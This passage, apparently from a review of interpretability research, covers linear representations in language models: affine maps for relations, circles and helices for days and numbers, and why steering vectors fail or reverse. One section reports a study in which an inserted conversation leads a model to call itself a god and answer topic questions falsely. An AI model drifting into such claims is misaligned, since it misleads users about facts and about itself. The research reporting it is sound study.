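Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, repeated the test on a newer model, OLMo-3-7B. These are some of their results:

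| Relation | Subjects per answer | Map agrees with model |
|---|---|---|
| Person and native language | 30.6 | 92% |
| Country and capital | 1.0 | 88% |
| Landmark and country | 9.2 | 80% |
| Company and headquarters | 4.1 | 54% |
| Country and currency | 1.3 | 40% |
| Person and father | 1.0 | 7% |
| Company and CEO | 1.0 | 5% |

The exact percentages warrant some caution. The figure for capitals comes from fewer than ten test countries, and the researchers chose the best settings for each relation on the same subjects they used for scoring. They also scored only the first token of each answer. For 54 of 91 people, the model's answer to where they studied began with "University", so the map can be marked correct without identifying the university. Its scores on two relations about years were initially 100% because the first token was a space, and fell to 74% and 79% once this was corrected.

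Rohweder and colleagues also tested the roles of W and b in these maps, using 22 countries whose capital isn't their largest city. The map for capitals gave the correct capital for 12 of them. When they replaced its W with the one from the map for largest cities but kept b, it still gave 12 correct capitals. With b alone, it gave none. This suggests that W extracts information about the country and b determines which fact about the country the map returns. W isn't fully interchangeable, though, because one taken from a prompt about currencies gave only 6 correct capitals.

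### Frequency in the training data

To investigate why capitals fit so much better than CEOs, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, counted how often the subject and the answer occur together in the training data. They used GPT-J and two sizes of OLMo, an open model whose developers publish its training data and earlier versions saved during training. For the OLMo models, they searched about two trillion tokens for more than 10,000 names and terms.

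They measured how often an edit like the one from Miles Davis to Cat Stevens gave the intended answer. Across relations, this success rate correlated more strongly with the average number of times the subject and answer occurred together (0.82) than with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the answer alone (0.59).

Average success was above 90% for relations whose pairs appeared together more than about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B's training data, 2,000 times in GPT-J's and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B's. The OLMo thresholds held throughout training, so a relation with enough examples could fit an affine map early on. Larger models seem to need fewer examples, but three models are too few to be sure.

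Lee and colleagues use earlier work to contrast two relations in GPT-J and OLMo-7B. Countries and capitals often occur together, and their relation has a linear representation. Companies and CEOs occur together less often, and for them a linear representation is listed as "not found". The models may use a non-linear representation for this relation, or a linear one that the method misses.

A model can also answer correctly when no affine map fits. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but edits worked only 44% of the time. A star and its constellation appeared together about 21 times on average.

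Merullo and colleagues don't claim that frequency causes linearity, because showing this would require retraining the models on altered data. There is some reason to doubt that it does, since word-vector arithmetic still worked almost as well when Korchinski and colleagues removed the co-occurrences of analogy pairs from their Wikipedia table. Language models could differ from word vectors, or frequent pairs could involve subjects the model has learned more about.

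The link was also weaker in OLMo-3-7B, where Rohweder and colleagues found a correlation of 0.46 between co-occurrence and how often the map agreed with the model. They counted co-occurrence by whole document and didn't test edits, so the two correlations aren't directly comparable.

They better predicted which relations fit an affine map, with a correlation of 0.74, using a measure that doesn't involve the relation at all. They placed each subject in the phrase "is known for" and used the model's derivatives to estimate which words the subject's activation made more likely. Relations tended to fit an affine map when their answers ranked high among these words. A country's capital ranks high, but a company's CEO rarely does. If this explanation is right, whether a relation looks linear depends largely on what the model encodes about the subject before the prompt specifies the relation.

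## Which concepts do not lie along a single line?

No single vector u can take every day of the week to the next one, for the same reason that no vector can take every word to its synonym. Adding u seven times leads from Monday back to Monday, so 7u = 0. Then u = 0, and all seven days would have the same vector.

The proof rules out an exact shift, but the king-queen query often succeeds without one, so an approximate shift might still work. To check, put the seven days on a circle of radius 1, 360/7 ≈ 51.4 degrees apart, with Monday at (1, 0). Tuesday is then at (0.623, 0.782), and the shift from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.377, 0.782). Thursday is at (−0.901, 0.434), and adding the shift gives (−1.278, 1.216), which is at an angle of 136 degrees. Since Thursday is at 154 degrees and Friday at 206, the nearest day is still Thursday. The shift has moved the point backwards, towards Wednesday.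 These are the results for the whole week:

| Starting day | Angle before | Angle after the shift | Nearest day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | 51° | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | 51° | 81° | Wednesday |
| Wednesday | 103° | 109° | Wednesday |
| Thursday | 154° | 136° | Thursday |
| Friday | 206° | 165° | Thursday |
| Saturday | 257° | 198° | Friday |
| Sunday | 309° | 0° | Monday |

The shift correctly moves three days forward by one, leaves two where they were and moves two back by one. Steering vectors are usually built by averaging over many pairs, but here that makes the result worse. The seven shifts from one day to the next add up to zero, so their average is the zero vector.

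A rotation of 360/7 degrees works for all seven days:

(x, y) → (0.623x − 0.782y, 0.782x + 0.623y)

Rotating Thursday's point by one day gives (−0.901, −0.434), which is Friday. The rotation is an affine map, so the step can stay the same size while its direction depends on the starting day.

A steering vector could set the day to Thursday, even though no single vector advances every day by one. Adding three times Thursday's vector to any of the seven days gives a result within 20 degrees of Thursday, although it is two to four times as far from the centre as a normal day. A linear probe can also recognise Thursday, because the dot product with Thursday's vector is 1 for Thursday and at most 0.623 for any other day.

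### Circles for days and months

Some language models represent the days of the week on a circle. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found these circles with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Because it is trained to use as few vectors as possible each time, it tends to cover a circle with many vectors that point to different parts of it, instead of using two axes. The researchers therefore grouped dictionary vectors with high cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and looked at the resulting shapes. They found circles for days and months in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and for the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2.

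A two-dimensional feature could just be two separate features, such as latitude and longitude, which can vary independently. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if you can't rotate and shift the axes so that it splits into independent parts or into parts that are never active together. The coordinates of a point on a unit circle aren't independent, since if the first is 1, the second must be 0. When they ranked 1,000 groups from GPT-2 by an approximate version of this test, the three circles came 9th, 15th and 28th.

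To see whether models use the circles, they wrote prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". These are the numbers of correct answers:

| Model | Days (of 49) | Months (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the task, so a circle alone doesn't show that a model can calculate with it.

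For Llama and Mistral, the researchers fitted a linear map from the activation at the day's token to a unit circle. They then replaced one day's point with another's, such as Monday's with Friday's, and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts, so that no other trace of Monday could affect the answer. In the early layers, this had almost the same effect as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt about Friday. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token.

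The fitted map by itself is weak evidence of a circle. Even if the seven days were all equally far apart, whatever order you chose, some plane would show them as a perfect circle in that order. But for many layers, the circle also appeared in the two directions in which the activations varied most, which the researchers found without using the order of the days. They also moved the point to places inside and outside the circle, and Mistral's answer depended on the angle. In a separate test, phrases like "very early on Tuesday" landed closer to Monday than "Tuesday" did, and "very late" landed closer to Wednesday.

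*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that days and months form cycles in both the activations and the output probabilities of Llama 3.1 8B, and recommends steering along such curves.

### Numbers on a helix

Whole numbers don't repeat, so a model could place them along a line and make "add one" a constant shift. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a line combined with several circles in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They model the activation for a number a between 0 and 99 as a fixed matrix multiplied by a list that contains a itself and, for each period T = 2, 5, 10 and 100, the pair

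cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)

The whole structure is called a generalized helix because with only one circle it would be an ordinary helix, which winds around as it moves forward. The numbers 7, 17 and 27 share a point on the circle with period 10, since a number's position on that circle depends only on its last digit. On the circle with period 2, odd numbers are at one point and even numbers at another.

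Adding a fixed number n moves the point n units along the line and rotates it by 360n/T degrees around each circle of period T. This is an affine map but not a constant shift. Even adding 10, which leaves the point's position on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 unchanged, rotates it by 36 degrees around the circle with period 100.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix on addition prompts. They replaced the activation for one number with the helix's value for another and measured how much the score of the new correct answer rose. In GPT-J, the best layer gave these results:

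| Replacement | Rise in score |
|---|---|
| The other number's full activation | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 |
| The nine directions of greatest variance | 6.13 |
| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the correctly ordered helix doesn't succeed just because it has many adjustable terms. The correctly ordered helix did worse than the directions of greatest variance on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0, so numbers may have other structure that it misses.

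"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" proposes that a model adds two numbers by adding their angles on each circle. On the circle with period 10, the number 7 is at 252 degrees and 5 is at 180. The sum is 432 degrees, or 72 after a full turn, which is the position of 2, the last digit of 12. Activations at the last token fit the helix for the sum well, and GPT-J's feedforward networks at layers 14 to 18 seem to build it.

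Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the step that combines the angles. Rotating by a fixed amount is affine, but when both numbers vary, the calculation needs products such as cos(a)cos(b), which no affine map can compute. Adding numbers represented along a line would not need these products. They conjecture that models use circles because circles are more accurate, just as written digits are more precise than a slide rule.

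### Counting the characters in a line

A linear probe can read a quantity almost perfectly even if its representation is curved. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text with a fixed line width. Whether the next word fits depends on how many characters the line already contains, so the model has to track that count. A linear probe on an early layer accounts for 98.5% of the variance in the count (R² = 0.985).

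But when the researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a curve rather than a straight line. The curve twists through six dimensions, which contain 95% of the variance. The probe can still succeed on such a curve, just as your height on a spiral staircase tells you which step you are on, even though moving straight up from one step doesn't take you to the next.

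In one prompt with a 42-character line, Gurnee and colleagues subtracted the average activation for 42 and added the average for another count, keeping the change within the six dimensions. This was enough to change whether the model broke the line. The combined change depended on both the old count and the new one. When they instead removed the six dimensions, the model's predictions got much worse only where the next token was a line break.

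They give two reasons for the curve. One is that it can keep the counts apart without making the vectors much longer. If 150 counts were equally spaced on a line through the origin, the last vector would be 150 times as long as the first, and transformers repeatedly rescale activations, which would squeeze the large counts together.

The other reason is that the model has to detect when the count approaches the line width. Attention heads compare vectors using dot products. If both quantities lay on lines, the dot product would be proportional to count × width, so it would keep growing as the count rises instead of peaking where the two match. With curves, a head can rotate one to line up with the other, and the dot product is then highest when the count is slightly below the width. The cosine between matching counts and widths is at most about 0.25 before this rotation and close to 1 afterwards.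 Several heads do this with different offsets, because one alone would not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17.

The last step is linear. Late in the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word vary in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't.

T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* reports features in open models that are most active at a particular position in a line of text, as Gurnee and colleagues found in Claude. The evidence for an exact helix is weaker. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), an idealised helix accounted for only 18% of the variance in an untuned model over counts from 20 to 300. Fine-tuning a model towards the helix gave an average line-breaking error of 7.3 characters, while fine-tuning towards an evenly spaced straight line gave 8.4. Training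 on the line-breaking task itself gave 4.6.

### Storing position by size

All of these curves lie in subspaces that researchers can find and edit. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes a different kind of storage. The researchers trained small recurrent networks to read up to nine random tokens and repeat them in order. The network's state after the last token must hold the whole sequence, and they expected a separate subspace for each position.

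Csordás and colleagues trained recurrent networks to repeat a sequence of tokens. The largest networks stored the token at each position in a separate linear subspace. The smallest used the same direction for a given token at every position and encoded the position in the vector's magnitude, which the researchers compare to the layers of an onion.

For example, you can store the digits 7, 3 and 5 as the single number 7.35. Adding 0.5 changes the second digit from 3 to 8, whatever the other digits are. But no linear probe can read the second digit, because it returns to 0 after 9 as the stored number grows, while a linear function can only rise or fall steadily. The stored number also has only one dimension, so no subspace holds the second digit alone. To read the second digit, you first have to identify the 7 and subtract it.

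The networks read their state in a similar way. They output the largest token, receive it back as input, remove it from the state and move on to the next. In networks with 64 numbers in their state, probes that removed one token at a time could recover the whole sequence, but neither a linear nor a non-linear probe could recover it all at once.

Csordás and colleagues also tried to replace individual tokens in the state. One method looked for a subspace for each position, another for a subspace for each pair of neighbouring tokens, and the third added the difference between two token vectors, scaled according to position. The table shows how often each edit produced the intended sequence:

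| Numbers in the state | One subspace per position | One subspace per pair | Scaling by position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

Scaling works even in large networks that have a subspace for each position, so its success doesn't prove that a network stores position only by magnitude. The failure of both subspace methods in the smallest networks is stronger evidence. These networks may use magnitude to save space, because they then need only 30 directions, one for each possible token, instead of one for each token at each position. This storage method suits a list that the network reads in order but may be much less useful for other tasks.

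### Why training produces curves

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that two representations have higher cosine similarity when the feature values they represent are closer. Two vectors of length 1 with cosine c are √(2 − 2c) apart, so if c depends only on how far apart two nearby dates are, equal steps in the calendar become equal steps along the curve of their representations. The paper proves that the length of the shortest path between two values along the curve is then proportional to the length of the shortest path between the values themselves. This explains why a curve would match the concept's geometry, but not why similarity should depend on distance.

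Word statistics may explain why some concepts, such as the months, lie on a circle. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) derives circles from tables in which the co-occurrence of two words depends only on how far apart they are in a sequence such as the calendar. Months roughly fit this pattern. For example, *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) notes that January and February occur together about as often as November and December.

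The seasons make a small example. Suppose that these are their PMI values:

| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Summer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Autumn | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Winter | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

You can break this table into eigenvectors, as Korchinski and colleagues did for words with attributes such as royalty and gender. The eigenvalues are 4, 2, 2 and 0, and the resulting vectors are

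spring (1, 1, 0), summer (1, 0, 1), autumn (1, −1, 0), winter (1, 0, −1)

The first number is the same for all four seasons, and the other two place the seasons around a circle in the right order. The dot products of these vectors match the table exactly. The method that produces parallelograms for independent attributes therefore also produces circles for cyclic concepts.

With more points, the eigenvectors are waves that go around the cycle once, twice, three times and so on. If each word is similar only to its close neighbours, the faster waves matter too, and the circle has ripples. Gurnee and colleagues use a similar argument to explain the ripples in the character-count curve.

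*Symmetry in language statistics* reports that the months still form a circle after the removal of all sentences that name two months, as long as the embeddings have an intermediate number of dimensions. This is probably because other words that appear near the months, perhaps "snow" and "harvest", carry the same information, just as other context words do for analogy pairs such as "king" and "queen".

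*Group-Invariant Statistics* extends the theory to other symmetries, including those of chords in Bach's chorales and objects in the night sky. Its mathematics applies to word embeddings, but it only suggests that the activations of large language models follow the same rule.

### Is a circle a linear representation?

Researchers disagree about whether circles refute the linear representation hypothesis, mainly because they define "linear" differently. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah, who had helped write *Toy Models of Superposition*, responded to the findings of Engels and colleagues. He acknowledged that the definition in *Toy Models* had mixed up two claims. One is that every feature is one-dimensional. The other is that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense, which means that

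- when two features are present, the activation contains the sum of their vectors
- when a feature is more intense, its vector gets longer but keeps its direction.

Olah thinks the second claim matters much more, because researchers would have to rethink a great deal if features didn't add and scale in this way. Most methods for studying networks would need little change if some features had several dimensions.

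A circle can satisfy his definition. Each day has its own ray from the centre, and points further along the ray represent that day more strongly. The circles in GPT-2 seem to work this way, since the direction of greatest variance mostly tracked intensity, which set the radius.

Lee and colleagues use the first definition when they list circles and spirals as counterexamples to the strong hypothesis, and so do Kantamneni and Tegmark when they count their helix as evidence against it. Engels and colleagues accept that their features can be called linear, because they lie in a small linear subspace, or non-linear, because that subspace has more than one dimension. Their paper was originally called *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, and the current title adds "One-Dimensionally". Yao and colleagues also consider a circle compatible with linearity if the claim is about a plane instead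 of a line.

Even if everyone agrees on the definition, the seven days could be either a single circular feature or seven separate features whose directions happen to lie in one plane. Olah suggests looking for points between the days. If "midnight on Tuesday" falls between Tuesday and Wednesday, it is more natural to treat the circle as a single feature. The results for "very early" and "very late" suggest a single feature, though they come from one layer of one model. For character counts, Gurnee and colleagues found that ten separate features can rebuild most of the curve, and they regard the separate features and the curve as equivalent descriptions.

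Storing a token's position in the length of its vector is a counterexample under either definition, because making the vector longer changes the token's place in the sequence instead of its intensity. This would be a bigger problem for current methods than a circular representation, but so far the evidence comes only from small recurrent networks on a simple task. Csordás and colleagues think transformers could learn something similar, but they haven't tested this.

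## Why does the same added vector act differently in different contexts?

Even if a concept lies along a straight line, adding the same vector can change a model's output a lot on one prompt, hardly at all on another, and in the wrong direction on a third. The representation may have changed, so that the direction no longer encodes what it did in the prompts used to find it. It's also possible that the representation is the same but later layers respond to it differently.

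In an invented example, a model should output "yes" for a true statement and "no" for a false one, except on "opposite day", when it should do the reverse. At a middle layer, the first coordinate, t, is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The second, m, is 1 on normal days and −1 on opposite day. The later layers multiply the two, so the score for "yes" minus the score for "no" is t × m. Adding (1, 0) raises this difference by 1 on normal days and lowers it by 1 on opposite day. The same direction represents truth on both days, so a probe that reads t is right on both.

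Now suppose that an earlier layer does the multiplication, so the first coordinate already holds t × m and the later layers just read it. The model gives the same answers as before, but the two tests come out the other way round:

| | Probe for truth on opposite day | Adding (1, 0) on opposite day |
|---|---|---|
| Later layers multiply | correct | favours "no" |
| Representation moves | reversed | favours "yes", as on normal days |

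So a probe can reverse when steering doesn't, and steering can reverse when a probe doesn't.

### How later layers change the effect

Let o(h) be the list of scores that the model gives to every token when the activation at the chosen layer is h. If α is small, then

o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJ(x)v

where x is the prompt and J(x) is the Jacobian, which here relates small changes in h to changes in the scores. In the version of the invented model that multiplies late, J(x) is (m, t) for the difference between "yes" and "no", so J(x)v is m when v is (1, 0). The vector is the same on both days, but the Jacobian isn't. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, use this approximation and note that its error grows with α². The averaged Jacobians that Hernandez and colleagues used for relations hide exactly this variation between prompts.

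Normalisation is one reason the Jacobian varies. Before each attention and feedforward step, a transformer rescales the activation to a standard length, so the effect of an added vector depends on the activation's original length. Adding a vector of length 5 at right angles to an activation of length 10 turns the activation by 27 degrees. If the activation has length 50, the same addition turns it by only 6 degrees.

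*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports that activation lengths differ considerably between layers and between families of models, so the same steering strength can be negligible in one layer or model and overwhelming in another. Its experiments set the length of the added vector to a fraction of each activation's length. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) compares six steering methods and attributes the change in meaning mainly to the activation's angle, while finding that its length affects how stable the text is. At high strengths, a modest increase in length reduced the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, by a factor of up to 1.8 without changing the meaning much.

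Normalisation also limits the effect of a very strong vector. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) prove in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* that as α grows, the model's scores approach those it would give if the last activation were v alone. In that limit, the prompt has no influence on the output. When they steered towards joy at a strength of 200, the most likely next tokens included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter".

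### Saturation and competition between tokens

The softmax also makes a vector's effect on the probabilities depend on context, even if the vector always changes the scores by the same amount. For example, a vector that adds 1 to the log-odds of "yes" over "no" raises the probability of "yes" from 50% to 73%, but from 99% to only 99.6%, because the softmax is nearly saturated there. Attention heads also use a softmax to set how much weight each position gets, so a head that already puts almost all its weight on one token may hardly respond to the vector.

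Tokens also compete with each other. Taimeskhanov and colleagues study a simplified model in which steering multiplies the probability of each token by exp(αM), before rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. Here M is the token's average log-probability after contexts with the concept minus its average after contexts without it. Suppose that M is 0 for "table", 1 for "happy" and 2 for "ecstatic", and that you steer two prompts with a strength of 2.25:

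| | Prompt A before | Prompt A after | Prompt B before | Prompt B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| table | 90% | 34% | 50% | 4% |
| happy | 9% | 32% | 40% | 29% |
| ecstatic | 1% | 34% | 10% | 68% |

"Happy" becomes more likely in prompt A and less likely in prompt B, although the vector changes the scores by the same amounts in both. In prompt B, the probability of "happy" peaks at a steering strength of about 0.8, then falls as "ecstatic" becomes more likely. The combined probability of the two words still rises in both prompts, so steering seems to have reversed in prompt B only if you measure "happy" alone.

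Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model, the probability of most tokens rises and then falls like this, peaking at a strength that depends on the prompt. They also prove that the probability of the target concept as a whole follows an S-shaped curve. The model assumes that each context contains only one concept, which is rarely true of real prompts. The researchers found the same rise and fall in language models, where the S-shaped curve also mostly held, except in some cases where punctuation dominated the output.

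### Directions that reverse during a conversation

A probe doesn't use the later layers, so neither the Jacobian nor the softmax can explain a change in its output. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found such changes in Gemma 3 27B.

They had a language model write yes-or-no questions and then rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was correct. They checked the questions by hand. In the resulting sets, "yes" and "no" were correct equally often, so a probe couldn't succeed just by recognising the word "yes". Some questions were generic, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. Others concerned the topic of a particular conversation, such as whether the model experiences qualia (subjective conscious experiences).

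The researchers gave the model each question twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and recorded the activation at the answer token. They then trained a logistic regression, a linear probe that outputs log-odds, to tell factual answers from non-factual ones. It learned from 90% of the generic questions, and they kept the rest for testing. Writing φ for the probe's output, they summarised its performance as

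margin = sum over all questions of [φ(factual answer) − φ(non-factual answer)]

If the factual answer scores 3 and the non-factual one −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores swap, it adds −5. If both original scores fall by 4, it still adds 5, so anything that affects both scores equally leaves the margin unchanged.

The first test added an exchange announcing opposite day to the conversation, then two example questions with wrong answers. The margin on new factual questions shrank after the announcement and became negative after the examples. A probe for ethical answers also reversed, as did both probes in another model, Qwen3 14B.

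Perhaps these probes had only learned to detect the answer the model was supposed to give, which is usually the factual one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore retrained the factuality probe on data that included opposite-day prompts, with the factual answers still labeled as factual. They then inserted two existing conversations that Gemma hadn't produced. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness, and in the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god.

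The margin on generic questions stayed roughly the same throughout both conversations, but on questions about the topic of the conversation it became negative. This happened at nearly every layer where the probe had worked to begin with. The model's own answers changed in a similar way:

| Questions | Correct with no conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% | 95% |
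| The model's identity | 90% | 87% | 63% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% | not reported |
| Chakras | 78% | not reported | 0% |

A strongly negative margin means that the probe's direction still separates the two answers, but with the labels swapped. If the model no longer represented the facts, you would expect a margin near zero.

Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the representation follows the role the model is playing. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the margin switched back and forth with the speaker. When the researchers followed the chakras conversation with an exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies, the margin partly recovered. Whether Gemma had produced the conversation itself made little difference. Clearly fictional stories had a much weaker effect. A story about a civilisation inside the sun barely changed the margin, and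 one about a conscious language model changed it somewhat more.

The reversal was slightly weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change. This could be an effect of size, or the smallest model may be worse at using context. The results from Qwen3 14B were uninformative because it answered only 52% of the consciousness questions correctly even without a conversation, about the same as guessing.

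They also tested steering with a different direction, taken from the token just before the answer. With no conversation, adding this direction made Gemma more likely to answer "yes" to the questions about chakras. After the chakras conversation, it made "no" more likely. But on the consciousness questions, steering had a similar effect before and after the conversation, even though the factuality probe had reversed. The two tests used different directions at different positions, so the reversed probe can't by itself explain the reversed steering, which could also have come from later layers responding differently to the added vector.

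The paper acknowledges that it tested only a few conversations and a narrow set of concepts. Because it read factuality after the answer was already in the text, it can't show that the probed directions cause the model's answers. It also doesn't identify the mechanism that produces the changes.

Further training can also change a direction. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared a small Qwen model with a version that had received reinforcement learning on maths problems. A single direction could still separate reasoning questions from factual ones almost perfectly, but the cosine between the old and new directions averaged only 0.45. The study covered one model and 400 questions, and vocabulary alone was enough to classify 96% of the questions. Nabi did not test whether a steering vector from the old model still worked in the new one.

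### How often steering goes the wrong way

Researchers noticed that steering was unreliable before they had these explanations. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested steering in chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, using 40 sets of two-answer questions on traits such as sycophancy. For each input, they steered at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, measured the score of the answer that showed the trait minus the score of the other answer, and fitted a line to the results. A positive slope means steering works as intended.

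The slopes varied widely within every set, and some were negative. In several sets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half the inputs. Since Tan and colleagues measured scores instead of probabilities, saturation of the final softmax can't explain these results. At low strengths, the slope is roughly the difference between the two answers' entries in J(x)v, so a negative slope means this difference has the wrong sign for that input.

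Part of the variation came from the answer format. Steering tended to work better when the desired answer was "Yes" than when it was "No", and in some sets it worked better towards "A" or towards "B". This happened even though the researchers had balanced these labels in the training data, so balancing alone doesn't solve the problem. When they added instructions to the prompt that encouraged or discouraged the trait, the vectors usually still worked, but less well on average. The vectors carried over best when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts, which is a drawback because people often want to steer a model towards behaviour it doesn't normally show.

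The same traits tended to be hard to steer in both models. To find out why, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, examined the activations used to build the vectors. They tested Llama 2 7B on 36 sets of questions and found that steering moved about a third of the inputs the wrong way, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across sets.

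Braun and colleagues measured the cosine between each steering vector and the paired differences averaged to make it. When the cosines were high, the vector had a larger effect and less often produced the opposite of the intended change. Steering also worked better when activations with the trait overlapped less with those without it along the vector's direction.

Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, shows how much the differences between paired examples cancel out when they are averaged into a steering vector. If the differences all pointed the same way, their average length would equal the length of the vector. In the sets that were easiest to steer, they were on average about twice as long as the vector, and in the hardest sets more than four times as long. Using more pairs is unlikely to help much. For most sets, a vector built from 150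 pairs already had a cosine above 0.95 with one built from 500, which can happen even if few of the individual differences resemble the average.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this to six models from three families and 38 sets of questions. Their best predictor of how well steering worked was the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance within the two groups of activations, with a correlation of 0.76. They point out that this doesn't show that better separation causes better steering.

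### Different vectors with the same effect

When a vector does work, it's tempting to conclude that the model itself represents the concept along that vector. But suppose that v₀ is a vector for which J(x)v₀ = 0. Then

J(x)(v + v₀) = J(x)v

so to a first approximation, v and v + v₀ have the same effect on the output. You can add any multiple of v₀, which gives infinitely many vectors that point in different directions and can't be told apart by what the model writes. Venkatesh and Kurapath call steering vectors "non-identifiable" for this reason.

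The proof has a gap because it treats J as the same for every prompt. To be undetectable in general, v₀ must satisfy J(x)v₀ = 0 for all prompts x. For example, adding a positive multiple of an activation h to h just before the final normalisation has almost no effect on the scores, because the normalisation rescales the result. But h points in a different direction for each prompt, so a vector that has almost no effect on one prompt can change the scores on another.

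Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that the activations of Llama 3.1 8B vary mainly in about 60 of their 4,096 dimensions, and they treat the other dimensions as having no effect on the output. However, they used only 200 prompts, so they couldn't have found more than 199 dimensions for any model. They also acknowledge that they didn't check whether the other dimensions are the ones the Jacobian maps to zero.

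Their experiments give the idea some support. They steered Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B towards five traits, including formality and politeness, and had separate classifiers score the text. Adding a random vector of length 1 at right angles to the steering vector changed the average scores by only about an eighth of a standard deviation.

However, adding a random vector as long as the steering vector changed the token scores 54% to 105% as much as the steering vector itself had. Venkatesh and Kurapath note that replacing the steering vector with a random one of the same length changed the scores even more. But in high dimensions, replacing a vector moves the activation about 1.4 times as far as adding one at right angles to it, which could account for much of the gap. So these vectors differ in their overall effects on the output, though they may affect one trait equally.

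Braun and colleagues found something similar incidentally when they built vectors for the same traits from seven types of prompt, for example with and without worked examples. Vectors for the same trait had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but all seven types had a positive effect on average and none clearly worked best. In the thesis, vectors with similar average effects could differ a good deal on individual inputs, and for some pairs of prompt types the effects were negatively correlated. A vector can therefore change average behaviour, which is the usual test, without being the direction the model uses.

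### Does failure mean that the representation is non-linear?

Braun's thesis concludes that steering is unreliable because a constant shift is too simple for representations that are often non-linear. If a trait lies on a curve, the differences between paired activations will point in different directions, as they do for the days of the week. Low agreement between the differences is therefore consistent with a curve, but it can also have other causes.

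For example, the trait may have a consistent direction that the average fails to recover. Suppose politeness is always (1, 0), but the polite prompts are also longer, which adds (0, 3). The steering vector is then (1, 3), no matter how many such prompts are averaged. Its cosine with the true direction is only 0.32, and it will mostly change whatever in the model is associated with length.

To test the role of recovery, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations as sums of feature directions, which made the target concept linear by design. In these activations, the statistic that best predicted steering in real models correlated at 0.91 with how closely the steering vector matched the true direction. Poor separation can therefore mean that the vector is a bad estimate, even when the concept is a direction. A test on artificial data can't measure how often this happens in real models.

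The thesis also contains a hint that some hard-to-steer traits might be linearly readable. In one set, activations with and without the trait overlapped along the steering vector, but a linear classifier found another direction along which they hardly overlapped. However, the classifier was fitted to only 1,000 activations with 4,096 entries each, and in that many dimensions a flat boundary can separate almost any 1,000 points, whatever their labels. You would need to test the direction on new activations to know whether it reflects the trait.

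Even a perfect estimate of a linear concept's direction can fail as a steering vector. In the invented model whose later layers multiply, truth lies along the same single direction on both days, yet adding that direction has the wrong effect on opposite day. So to show that a representation is non-linear, you have to examine the activations, as Engels and colleagues did when they found circles for the days of the week. The remedy also depends on the cause, since a better estimate of the vector won't help if the right vector's effect depends on the prompt.

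## When does changing a concept require a non-linear intervention?

When adding one fixed vector works on some activations and fails on others, the shift has to depend on the activation. An affine map, h → Wh + b, can shift each activation differently as long as W isn't the identity matrix, so such a shift isn't necessarily non-linear.

### Add, set and swap

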